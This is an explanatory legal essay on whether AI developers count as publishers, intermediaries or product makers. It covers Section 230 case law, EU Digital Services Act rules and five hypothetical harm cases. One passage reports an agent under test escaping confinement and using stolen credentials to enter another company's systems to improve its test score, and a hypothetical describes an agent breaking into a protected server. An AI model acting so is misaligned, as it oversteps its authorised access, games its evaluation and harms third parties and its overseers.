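# Publisher, intermediary or product manufacturer: how liability law classifies AI model developers

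## The three legal labels and why the choice matters

People have begun to sue the companies that make generative AI models over false accusations, suicides and other harms. The courts hearing these suits mostly apply rules that are older than the technology and sort companies into categories. A publisher is liable for a statement as if it were its own. An intermediary stores or transmits other people's information, and statutes often free it from liability for what that information contains. A product manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by defects in its products.

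The same event can lead to opposite results under different labels. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a bank that a loan applicant has a criminal record, and the bank refuses the loan. If the law treats the chatbot's developer as a publisher, the applicant sues over the statement itself, because it was false and caused harm. If the developer is an intermediary, the applicant may lose before anyone examines whether the statement was true. If the developer is a manufacturer, the applicant has to identify a flaw in the chatbot and then persuade a court that product law, which developed around physical injury and property damage, covers a refused loan at all.

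Three parties usually influence the outcome. The developer is the company that trains a model and makes it available. The deployer is a business that builds the model into its own service or uses it in its work, and the user is the person who types the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, gives the example of one company designing a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's system. Often the developer also runs the service. For example, OpenAI trains the GPT models and operates ChatGPT, the product built around them. Other developers release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

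### What a claimant must prove

Most claims for accidental harm are negligence claims, which allege that someone caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant (the person who sues) has to prove four things, which CALI's *Negligence Elements and Defenses*, a lesson for American law students, lists as duty, breach, causation and damages. If a garage forgets to tighten a wheel, and the wheel comes off and causes a crash that breaks somebody's leg, the garage has breached the duty of care it owed to its customer and to other people on the road. Causation has two parts. The crash would not have happened but for the loose wheel (cause in fact), and a sensible mechanic could have foreseen that kind of result (proximate cause). The damages are for the broken leg.

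According to an analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, developers owe a general duty to avoid harming the body or property of anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, but more limited duties where the harm is to reputation or feelings. So a man wounded by an attacker starts from a stronger position in negligence than an accountant who loses clients because of a damaged reputation.

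Foreseeability is a harder question because a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce in reply to a new request, and a user cannot predict which steps a model will take to carry out a vague instruction, as Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI*. One answer is to ask only whether that general kind of harm was foreseeable, as false accusations plainly are. Yao accepts this as a reason to impose a duty but thinks it leaves open how to divide fault among the user, the developer and anyone between them.

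Strict liability takes carelessness out of the claim. Teaching slides from UCLA School of Law (2023) present it as the rule for activities so dangerous that whoever engages in them pays for the harm regardless of intent or negligence; blasting with explosives is the usual instance. Product law borrows the idea in a weaker form. A car maker that took every reasonable precaution still pays if a wheel left the factory cracked, but the injured driver has to prove the crack. (For a flaw in the design, as opposed to an error in making one unit, the American test often comes close to negligence.)

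The difference matters more with AI than with wheels, because most of the evidence of carelessness is inside the company. According to Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proving what a developer should have done differently in a model with billions of adjustable numbers takes at least expertise and money, and ideally access to the company's own systems. For such reasons, much of the scholarship favors a regime other than negligence for AI. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence but wants courts to let a jury hear the case whenever a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, without further proof of a breach. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would keep relying on judges and general tort, contract and fraud law, and sees little need for new statutes.

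### A newspaper, a bookshop, a web host and a car maker

If a newspaper prints that a named accountant went to prison for fraud, an accountant who sues for defamation must show that the statement was about them, that other people read it, and that it would tend to damage their reputation. Under the common law developed by English and American judges, the accountant had to prove little more. *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* (Rozenshtein, 2023) explains that the newspaper could be liable even if it did not know the statement was defamatory. American constitutional law now also requires proof of some fault in most cases against the press. The main defence is truth. Quoting someone else is ordinarily no defence, because a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it. This rule is a problem for chatbots that paraphrase web pages.

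A bookshop that sells a book containing the same accusation is a distributor. It passes on others' statements and is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the wrong, which the accountant must prove along with everything else. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the reason for requiring knowledge in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down an ordinance that punished a bookseller for possessing an obscene book whether or not the seller knew what was in it. Under such a rule, booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would have less to read. A letter of complaint from the accountant can end the shop's protection by giving it reason to know.

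Now suppose the accusation appears on a website that runs on a hosting company's servers. The host is an intermediary, and its defence is a safe harbour, a statutory rule that frees an intermediary from liability for others' content, often on conditions. The American rule, Section 230 of the Communications Act, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The Congressional Research Service (2024), in *Section 230*, notes that the immunity does not cover content the service developed itself. The European Union and India attach more conditions, such as removing unlawful material in certain circumstances. To overcome a safe harbour, the accountant has to show that the host helped to make the statement or broke a condition.

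The car maker's position goes back to *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which a wooden wheel collapsed and threw the driver out. Buick had sold the car to a dealer and bought the wheel from another firm, but New York's highest court held that Buick could be liable to the driver because a reasonable inspection would have found the flaw. That was a negligence ruling, and American courts moved towards strict liability for products over the following half century. Today the driver must show that the car had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, that the defect was there when the car left the maker, and that it caused the injury. The maker can reply that the car was sound, that someone altered it later, or that the driver misused it unforeseeably. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees this approach as an advantage in AI cases because the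 inquiry concentrates on the product rather than the developer's often opaque practices.

### The two rulings that led to safe harbours

It was unclear whether early online services were more like newspapers or bookshops. CompuServe sold subscribers access to an electronic library with more than 150 discussion forums. Its Journalism Forum, which an outside firm managed, carried a daily newsletter, *Rumorville USA*, that called a competitor a "new start-up scam". The competitor sued CompuServe. In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), a federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe without a trial. The judge reasoned that CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter before it went online, and had no more editorial control over it than a library or newsstand would have. CompuServe was therefore a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statements, and the claimants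 had produced no evidence that it did.

Prodigy, a rival service with at least two million subscribers, advertised itself as a family-oriented network and likened itself to a newspaper. It screened messages automatically for offensive language and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. Messages on its "Money Talk" board called a share offering involving the brokerage Stratton Oakmont a "major criminal fraud". In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher. Prodigy objected that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but the judge answered that it had chosen editorial control for its benefits and had to accept the greater liability that came with it.

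Together, the rulings favored services that did not moderate, because a service that reviewed nothing was treated as a distributor, while one that removed some abuse became liable for the abuse it missed. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a "moderator's dilemma" and points out that *Cubby* alone had already given services a reason to stay ignorant of what they carried.

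Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit within months and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to have the ruling overturned, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Congress still passed Section 230 in 1996, and the accompanying committee report named overruling the Prodigy decision as one of its specific purposes. Rozenshtein notes that the text goes further than that purpose required. Instead of only barring courts from treating a service as a publisher because it moderates, Congress barred them from treating it as the publisher of other people's content at all. The European Union and India enacted safe harbours of their own in 2000.

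All of these rules rest on the premise that someone other than the service supplied the words. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that courts and commentators in the United States dispute whether generated text fits that premise, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) finds that the answer is also unclear under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

### Who supplies the words of an answer

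A text model is trained mostly on other people's writing, which the developer collects from across the internet and filters. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model typically predicts the next fragment of a text, over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly after each error. The weights end up storing patterns, though a model can reproduce some passages word for word. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour, for instance by having people rate sample answers and using an algorithm to strengthen the tendencies that earned good ratings. The developer or the deployer then writes standing instructions that users seldom see, adds filters that block some requests or answers, and may connect the model to a search engine.

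The system passes a user's prompt to the model along with the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the text of any web pages found by a search. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, the system selects one, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. No person chooses the words, and nothing in this basic procedure checks them against known facts. A model can therefore generate a false claim that a real accountant was convicted of fraud simply because similar sentences are common, and the claim reads as smoothly as a true one.

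Those who call the developer a publisher point to its tuning of the model, and to the fact that the model may have composed a sentence that existed nowhere before. Those who call it an intermediary point out that the prompt, the training texts and the retrieved pages all came from other people. Those who call it a manufacturer point to its design choices about which behaviour to reward and which safeguards to include or leave out. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, finds that nobody fits the American statute's division between host and author, because the user starts the exchange but does not control the output, the developer builds the model but does not write the particular reply, and the model is not a legal person.

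Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social-media algorithms, thinks courts can solve the puzzle by tracing the human decisions at each stage. On this view, a language model is like a die with astronomically many sides, and the developer did not pick the result but did decide how to weight the die. The argument is more persuasive for design claims than for defamation. Weighting the die is a good reason to hold a developer responsible for foreseeable bad results, but a defamation claim has always concerned a particular statement, and nobody at the company made the statement at issue. On the other hand, a court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it deleted messages that were already written, while a developer's tuning shapes the words before they exist.

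### Five test cases

Five hypothetical cases show how the three labels differ. In the "invented crime" case, a user asks a chatbot about a named accountant, and it falsely replies that the accountant has a conviction for fraud. The user passes the answer on, and the accountant loses clients.

In the encouraged suicide case, a distressed teenager confides in a chatbot every day for months. The chatbot's replies are affectionate throughout, but they come to present suicide as a reasonable way out, and the teenager dies by suicide.

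A man planning an attack asks a chatbot a series of questions and receives accurate facts that anyone could find in public sources. He uses them to injure several people.

To make a sexual deepfake, a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a real woman to an image tool and asks for a sexual picture of her. The tool makes the picture, and the user circulates it.

An AI agent is a system built on a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code runner, to carry out tasks with limited supervision. Suppose a business tells an agent to fetch a dataset. The agent finds the data on a third party's protected server, breaks in without being told to, and copies it.

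Something close to several of these has already happened. ChatGPT falsely linked an American radio host to an embezzlement scheme, and a 14-year-old's death led to a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing with its safety filters deliberately off escaped confinement and used stolen credentials to enter an unaffiliated company's systems. According to Hilbert, the episode lasted four and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 recovered actions, all in pursuit of a better test score.

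The user's role varies from case to case. In the encouraged suicide the user is the victim, in the deepfake and the attack the user is the main wrongdoer, and in the intrusion the user may have done nothing worse than give a loose instruction. The length of the causal chain also varies. Yao contrasts a request to draft an email, where the user reads the text and decides whether to send it, with a request to book a flight, where the system searches, compares, pays and confirms without another human decision. The intrusion is like the flight booking, in that the user had no chance to stop the agent.

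### One company, several labels

A company's label can change with the activity at issue. A newspaper is the publisher of its own articles and an intermediary for readers' comments on them. An AI company can likewise hold a different label for hosting images that users upload and share, for generating a false accusation with its own model, and for selling a companion chatbot with poor protection for children.

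Claimants choose their legal theory accordingly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) that claims that depend on treating a service as the publisher of others' information still face strong Section 230 defences, while claims about a system's design and safety features have sometimes gone ahead. The radio host sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025 under the ordinary rules on fault and damages. In the Character Technologies case, the claimant argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product, and a federal judge in Florida largely refused the company's motion to dismiss. A company files such a motion to end a case early on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, give no legal claim, so the judge did not decide whether they were true. A family suing over an encouraged suicide can plead negligence, defective design and failure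 to warn against one developer in one complaint, and if a court finds that a safe harbour bars one of those claims, it still has to rule on the others.

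## Intermediary in the United States: does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 can give an American developer a defence that ends a lawsuit over its model's output before the court considers whether the output was false or dangerous. It stops courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". For AI, most of the argument is about the phrase "another information content provider". *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online. Because partial responsibility is enough, a company that hosts a statement can also be one of its authors, and it then has no immunity for that statement.

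Where the immunity does apply, it is very strong. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL, which was slow to act. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 rules out a distributor's liability as well as a publisher's, so AOL's knowledge of the posts made no difference. The letter of complaint that would expose a bookshop therefore does nothing to a web host. If chatbot developers have the same status, a developer could ignore an accountant's complaints about an invented crime and still defeat the defamation claim. (Congress did leave exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.)

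### The argument for immunity

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, uses a three-part test for Section 230 immunity, quoted in a California ruling on FindLaw. An AI developer is protected only if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claimant is trying to treat it as a publisher or speaker under state law, and the information comes from another content provider.

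OpenAI can easily show that ChatGPT is an interactive computer service, since many people reach it over the internet. The statute's definition also covers makers of certain software, including tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". It is less clear whether a developer that only publishes a model's weights qualifies, because the definition requires a service that gives several users access to a server, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop may not be using a server.

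A defamation claim treats the defendant as a publisher almost by definition, but a claim that a company designed a chatbot carelessly may not. This is one reason the family in the case where a chatbot encouraged a suicide would sue over the design.

The defence is weakest on the remaining requirement, that someone else provided the information. A developer can argue that the information came from the user's prompt, the training data or a web page the system retrieved. The prompt is a poor candidate in the invented crime case, because the user supplied a name and a question and never mentioned fraud. The training data did come from other people, but if no document in it accuses the accountant, nobody else "provided" the accusation, which the model assembled from sentences about other accountants.

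The writers of those documents may also not have provided them in the sense the statute requires. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that the immunity covers material only if a reasonable person would think the sender meant it for publication online. Public web pages pass that test, but private messages may not.

The developer has a much stronger case for Section 230 protection when the chatbot repeats an accusation from a retrieved page, because someone else supplied the information. The remaining question is how much the system can change that information before the result becomes the developer's own.

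### What counts as helping to create the content

The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by an enlarged panel of Ninth Circuit judges. The website matched people looking for shared housing. To use it, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and select their preferences on the same points from menus. Two fair housing groups argued that this broke housing discrimination law. The court held that Section 230 gave the site no immunity for the questions or the profiles it built from the answers, but did give it immunity for what subscribers wrote in an open "Additional Comments" box.

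The court's rule was that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling doesn't count. But the judges gave the example of an operator who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal some artwork. The operator has changed one word out of many, and is responsible for the libel. (Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the same court held that the housing law did not reach the choice of a roommate, so losing the immunity did not mean losing the case.)

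Defenders of immunity for AI rely on the other half of the ruling, which protects neutral tools that users use unlawfully. Courts have applied that idea broadly. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), legitimate locksmiths complained that Google Maps displayed scam competitors at false locations. Google had turned the scammers' location details into map pins, which were in a sense new. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., still held Google immune, because the underlying information came from the scammers and Google's software treated every business alike.

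Search snippets are even closer to generated text. Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found a snippet that appeared to connect him with indecency with a child. Google's software had joined the end of one entry in a list of court cases to the start of the next, O'Kroley's unrelated lawsuit. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Google's automated trimming did not make it the author. That helps a developer whose chatbot shortens a page badly. But every word in the snippet was on the page, and an ellipsis marked the gap between the entries. A chatbot that wrote "O'Kroley has a conviction for indecency with a child" would have added the false connection itself, much like the operator who deleted "not".

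Autocomplete, the feature that suggests the rest of a search query, raises a smaller version of the same problem. Nobody at the search company chooses its suggestions, which are predictions based largely on queries that other people have typed. A language model also predicts the next words, but it can produce a sentence that no one has typed before. Their shared use of prediction is a weak basis for immunity, since the test in Roommates depends on who made the content unlawful, not on how the software works.

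### The scholars and the statute's authors

Within months of ChatGPT's release, commentators disagreed about whether Section 230 covered it. Jess Miers, a technology lawyer, argued in March 2023 that it should, because ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it and resembles search engines and autocomplete. Matt Perault, then a technology policy researcher at the University of North Carolina, argued that courts would probably find a language model at least partly responsible for developing its answers. He warned that the threat of lawsuits could discourage companies from releasing such tools.

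Later replies mostly agreed with Perault's reading of the statute's text. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2023 that a person defamed by ChatGPT is suing over words that OpenAI's own software composed, so nobody else provided the information. The same year, Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley wrote that the answer could depend on technical design, with a system that extracts passages from sources having a stronger claim to protection than one that composes freely. Their approach is more useful than a single answer for all generative AI, because one chatbot can do both in the same reply.

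The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, both said in 2023 that it does not cover what generative AI creates. Cox relied on the statute's definition, under which a service that helps create the content at issue has no immunity. Wyden said the section protects services for hosting and organising users' speech, and does not shield companies from the consequences of their own products. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades later. But Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in February 2023, during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, suggesting that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond choosing or digesting content. The Supreme Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

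### The closest rulings

The rulings nearest to the question mostly concern social networks. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a dispute over suspended accounts, a federal court in California dismissed claims under Section 230 because deciding whose posts to carry is a publisher's job. Generating text is very different from deciding whose posts to carry. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly suggests that a platform may be protected when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts, but may not be when it uses the technology to enhance or revise them.

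In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements in which scammers used his likeness to sell fake investments. Meta moved to dismiss, but Judge P. Casey Pitts let claims go forward. The scammers had supplied the raw material, but Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising tools had shaped the finished advertisements to attract more attention. Whether that was a material contribution depended on disputed facts.

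*Bouck v. Meta* went further, because Meta's tools allegedly wrote some of the advertisements' text. The claimants lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes one advertisement in which Kevin O'Leary, an investor on *Shark Tank*, appeared to promote a private group for stock tips. According to the complaint, the scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates text and images from an advertiser's message. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' ideas, but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

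On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case about the same kind of fraud, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The claimants argued that Meta's algorithms amplified the advertisements, which Seeborg called "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He thus treated Meta as immune for spreading a false statement but not for helping to write it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* traces this distinction to earlier Ninth Circuit decisions that treated recommendation and matching features as neutral tools.

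On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed Bouck under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 law that bars certain class actions brought under state law over false statements in securities sales. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped to create the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to investors, which the 1998 law covers. A second judge in the same district followed that reasoning in two similar cases on 17 July. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes this as a familiar pattern, in which the argument that defeats the immunity ruins the rest of the claim. The 1998 law is specific to securities, but a claimant who gets past Section 230 by calling a chatbot's developer an author must still prove everything required against an author.

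The March ruling also addressed Meta's argument that nobody at the company knew the advertisements were fraudulent because software had reviewed them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not rely on that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the judge gave too little attention to the hard question of when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. AI developers will make Meta's argument about chatbot answers that no employee saw.

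*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) suggests a different route around the immunity. TikTok's feed recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge" to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died attempting it. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit, but the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and two neighbouring states, revived much of it. Because the Supreme Court had recently described platforms' curated feeds as the platforms' own expressive activity, the Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's speech, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech.

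Anderson treats choosing among other people's videos as a company's own speech, and by that reasoning composing a new paragraph surely is too. But the reasoning is contested. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit treated the algorithmic arrangement of users' posts as ordinary publishing and upheld the immunity, and Suddeth supports that view. A claimant suing over generated text doesn't need Anderson, because Roommates and Bouck support the same result without deciding whether recommendations are speech.

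### Why developers have often left the defence out

OpenAI defended the radio host's defamation suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, without relying on Section 230, and Character Technologies based its motion to dismiss the Florida suicide case mainly on free speech instead. When another family sued OpenAI in August 2025, Semafor wrote that the big question was whether the company would invoke Section 230. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the section was not the right framework for the technology.

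The most likely explanation is that the defence is weak and that losing on it would help later claimants. They could all cite a ruling that a chatbot's developer is an information content provider, whereas a developer that wins on fault or causation leaves that question open. Developers also have other arguments. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued in a motion that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

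Section 230 is also somewhat awkward to combine with a free-speech defence. A company relying on Section 230 wants the words to be someone else's, but a free-speech defence is easier if the words are its own, although the company can also rely on its users' right to receive information. X did not have this problem when it sued to block a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, because users had posted the material. Even so, a federal judge threw out its argument that Section 230 overrides the law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

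The defence has also lost some of its practical value in California, where many of these companies are. An immunity is attractive largely because it can end a lawsuit before the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. In August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit (2026) dismissed Meta's appeals against rulings that had partly denied it Section 230 protection. An order made before a case ends can ordinarily be appealed immediately only if it conclusively settles a disputed question, concerns an important issue separate from the merits, and would be effectively unreviewable later. The panel held that these denials did not qualify. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects that services of all sizes will now find it harder to get such suits dismissed early. A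 developer denied immunity at the outset may have to go through a trial before a higher court considers the question.

### From hosting to authorship

Section 230 plainly covers a service that stores a picture a user uploaded. A faithful summary is somewhat further from pure hosting. Suppose a web page falsely states that the accountant went to prison for fraud, and a chatbot with a search tool finds the page and accurately condenses it. The accusation makes the text unlawful, and it came from the page. Under Roommates, the developer has a good argument that rephrasing the accusation did not materially contribute to its unlawfulness.

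On the other side, the model did create the sentence, and Goldman reads Bouck as possibly limiting protection to verbatim copying. The disagreement is about what "information" means. If it means the claim that the accountant went to prison, a paraphrase passes on someone else's information. If it means the exact words, every generated sentence is the developer's own information. The first reading fits defamation law better, because a reworded libel is still a libel. It also fits the statute's inclusion of tools that digest content.

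Small errors can end the protection. If the page reports that a jury acquitted the accountant and the summary mentions only the charge, the system has in effect deleted "not". Merging two people who share a name can also end the protection. A court would need to compare the answer with what the system retrieved, so a developer that keeps no record of the retrieved pages could struggle to prove its defence.

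Sexual deepfakes are a harder case. The user supplies the woman's photograph, asks for the sexual picture and later circulates it, so most of the blame is the user's. But the photograph was innocent, and the tool supplied the naked body that makes the new picture unlawful. The tool's contribution is larger than Meta's in Forrest and close to Meta's in Bouck, where it did not help Meta that the scammers had inspired the text.

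A dispute over a Minnesota law shows how the opposite view might go. The law bans tools that "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and its image generator Grok Imagine, sued to block it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued in an August brief that xAI was not speaking at all, since Grok Imagine only helps users create content. It quoted xAI's own description of the output as pictures "that users create", and relied on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a Section 230 case about a website that recommended discussion groups to its users. The state wanted to defeat a free-speech claim, but if a court adopted the state's description in a victim's lawsuit, xAI would have most of what it needs to claim immunity. The comparison with Dyroff is unconvincing on this point, because users of that website wrote every post themselves. By 2 October 2026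 a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

Victims have also sued xAI directly. In a suit filed in California, three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected the suit to test the boundaries of Section 230. On 28 September 2026, a California judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Some victims may avoid Section 230 immunity through its exception for intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit held that the exception covers a state-law claim over the commercial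 use of a person's likeness, but the Ninth Circuit limits it to federal intellectual property law.

In the invented-crime case, the developer is closer to an author than an intermediary. The user asked an ordinary question, no page contained the accusation, and the falsehood first appeared in the model's reply. The developer can't defend itself by calling the tool neutral, because the tool was not passing on anyone's unlawful message. Section 230 is less likely to matter here than in the other four test cases, and the accountant's main difficulties are proving fault and damage.

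### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question by legislation. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the immunity when the conduct behind a claim involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill's wording was broader than its purpose required, because a social network that used a language model to sort users' posts might have lost protection for those posts even though it had not written them.

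Other proposals would end Section 230 for everyone. In May 2024 the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed that it expire at the end of 2025, but it remained in force after that date. In December 2025 a group of senators led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal it two years after the bill became law. Repeal was still under discussion in August 2026, when Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argued that the courts had meanwhile eroded much of the law's usefulness.

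Repealing Section 230 would matter more to web hosts than to AI developers. The Congressional Research Service expects that the First Amendment might still block some claims over decisions to host or restrict other people's speech, though it would probably protect less than Section 230 does now. A developer whose model invents an accusation has made no such decision and would lose little immunity.

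## Intermediary in the European Union: the hosting exemption and the German rulings

European law protects intermediaries less than Section 230 does. An American web host can ignore a complaint about a defamatory post, but a European host that ignores a well-founded complaint can lose its protection. The rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation that applies directly in every member state and largely repeats the safe harbours the Union adopted in 2000. As under Section 230, the question for chatbot developers is whether a model's output counts as someone else's information. German judges have begun to rule on this, mostly against the companies.

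### Three exemptions

Articles 4 to 6 of the DSA cover three activities. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, carries information across a network. It is exempt if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. Caching means making automatic temporary copies so that information reaches later users faster, and here too the provider must leave the information unchanged. Hosting means storing "information provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user, at that user's request. Social networks and web-hosting companies are typical hosts.

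A developer can hardly be a conduit or a cache for replies that its own model writes, so it would have to rely on the hosting exemption. A host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not actually know about the content and, for damages claims, does not know of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it. Hosts must also give people an easy electronic way to report content, and a report counts as knowledge if a careful provider could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A letter from the accountant can therefore give a European host this knowledge, much as it can a bookshop.

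The DSA also lets a host look for illegal content in good faith without losing the exemption merely for doing so, whereas Prodigy's moderation exposed it to liability. Courts may still order an exempt host to end or prevent an infringement. The exemption therefore matters most when a claimant wants money, but the claimants in the German cases mainly wanted the companies to stop the alleged infringements.

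### The active-role test

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, limited the hosting exemption in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a case about sellers who offered counterfeit and unauthorised goods on eBay. The court held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the sellers' offers. A marketplace plays an active role if it promotes an offer or helps the seller improve how it looks, but not if it only stores offers and sets the terms of sale.

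*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) was more favourable to services. Users had uploaded music to YouTube and medical textbooks to a file-hosting service without permission. The court held that a platform does not take an active role merely because its software indexes uploads, offers a search function and recommends videos to suit each user. Knowing in general that some uploads infringe copyright does not remove the exemption either, because the platform has to know about specific illegal content.

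A developer would compare itself to YouTube, because a chatbot also works automatically and no employee sees the reply before the user does. A claimant would answer that if improving how a seller's offer is presented is too active, writing the whole text must be. But both judgments concerned services that handled material from their users. Under the DSA's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the provider itself instead of the user, including anything developed under the provider's editorial responsibility.

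### Did the user provide the answer?

A developer can argue in the EU, as in the United States, that the reply exists only because a user asked for it. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, adds that a search engine may return a summary instead of a list of links, because the DSA's definition of a search engine covers results "in any format".

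Bassini also recognizes the main objection, that the rules for intermediaries assume a provider that is essentially neutral about content other people made, while the provider's own system appears to create most of what a chatbot writes. A more literal objection resembles the one under Section 230. The hosting exemption covers only the information that the user provided, which in the example of the invented crime is a name and a question.

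The objection is much weaker for some other content a chatbot service stores. If a user uploads a photograph or saves instructions for a customised chatbot, the service is hosting in the ordinary sense. Search is harder to classify, because the DSA calls a search engine an intermediary service without clearly assigning it to one of the three exemptions. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that search engines should count as hosts and that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. Even on that view, a developer would have to show that the answer at issue came from a user or a web page.

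### The European Commission's label for ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a status for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. Its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to queries, including by searching the web. By January 2027 OpenAI must meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, mental well-being and elections.

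It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The designation was based on user numbers for the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the Union, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions, and think ordinary chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, fears that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, fall outside the strictest duties. If so, the designation would do little about harms like the encouraged suicide.

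Google Search and Bing were already designated under the DSA, so the Commission did not need a new designation to cover AI answers inside them. In March 2024 it asked both services for information about the risks of generative AI, including false answers. In February 2026 it indicated that AI models built into a designated service could fall under the DSA, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026).

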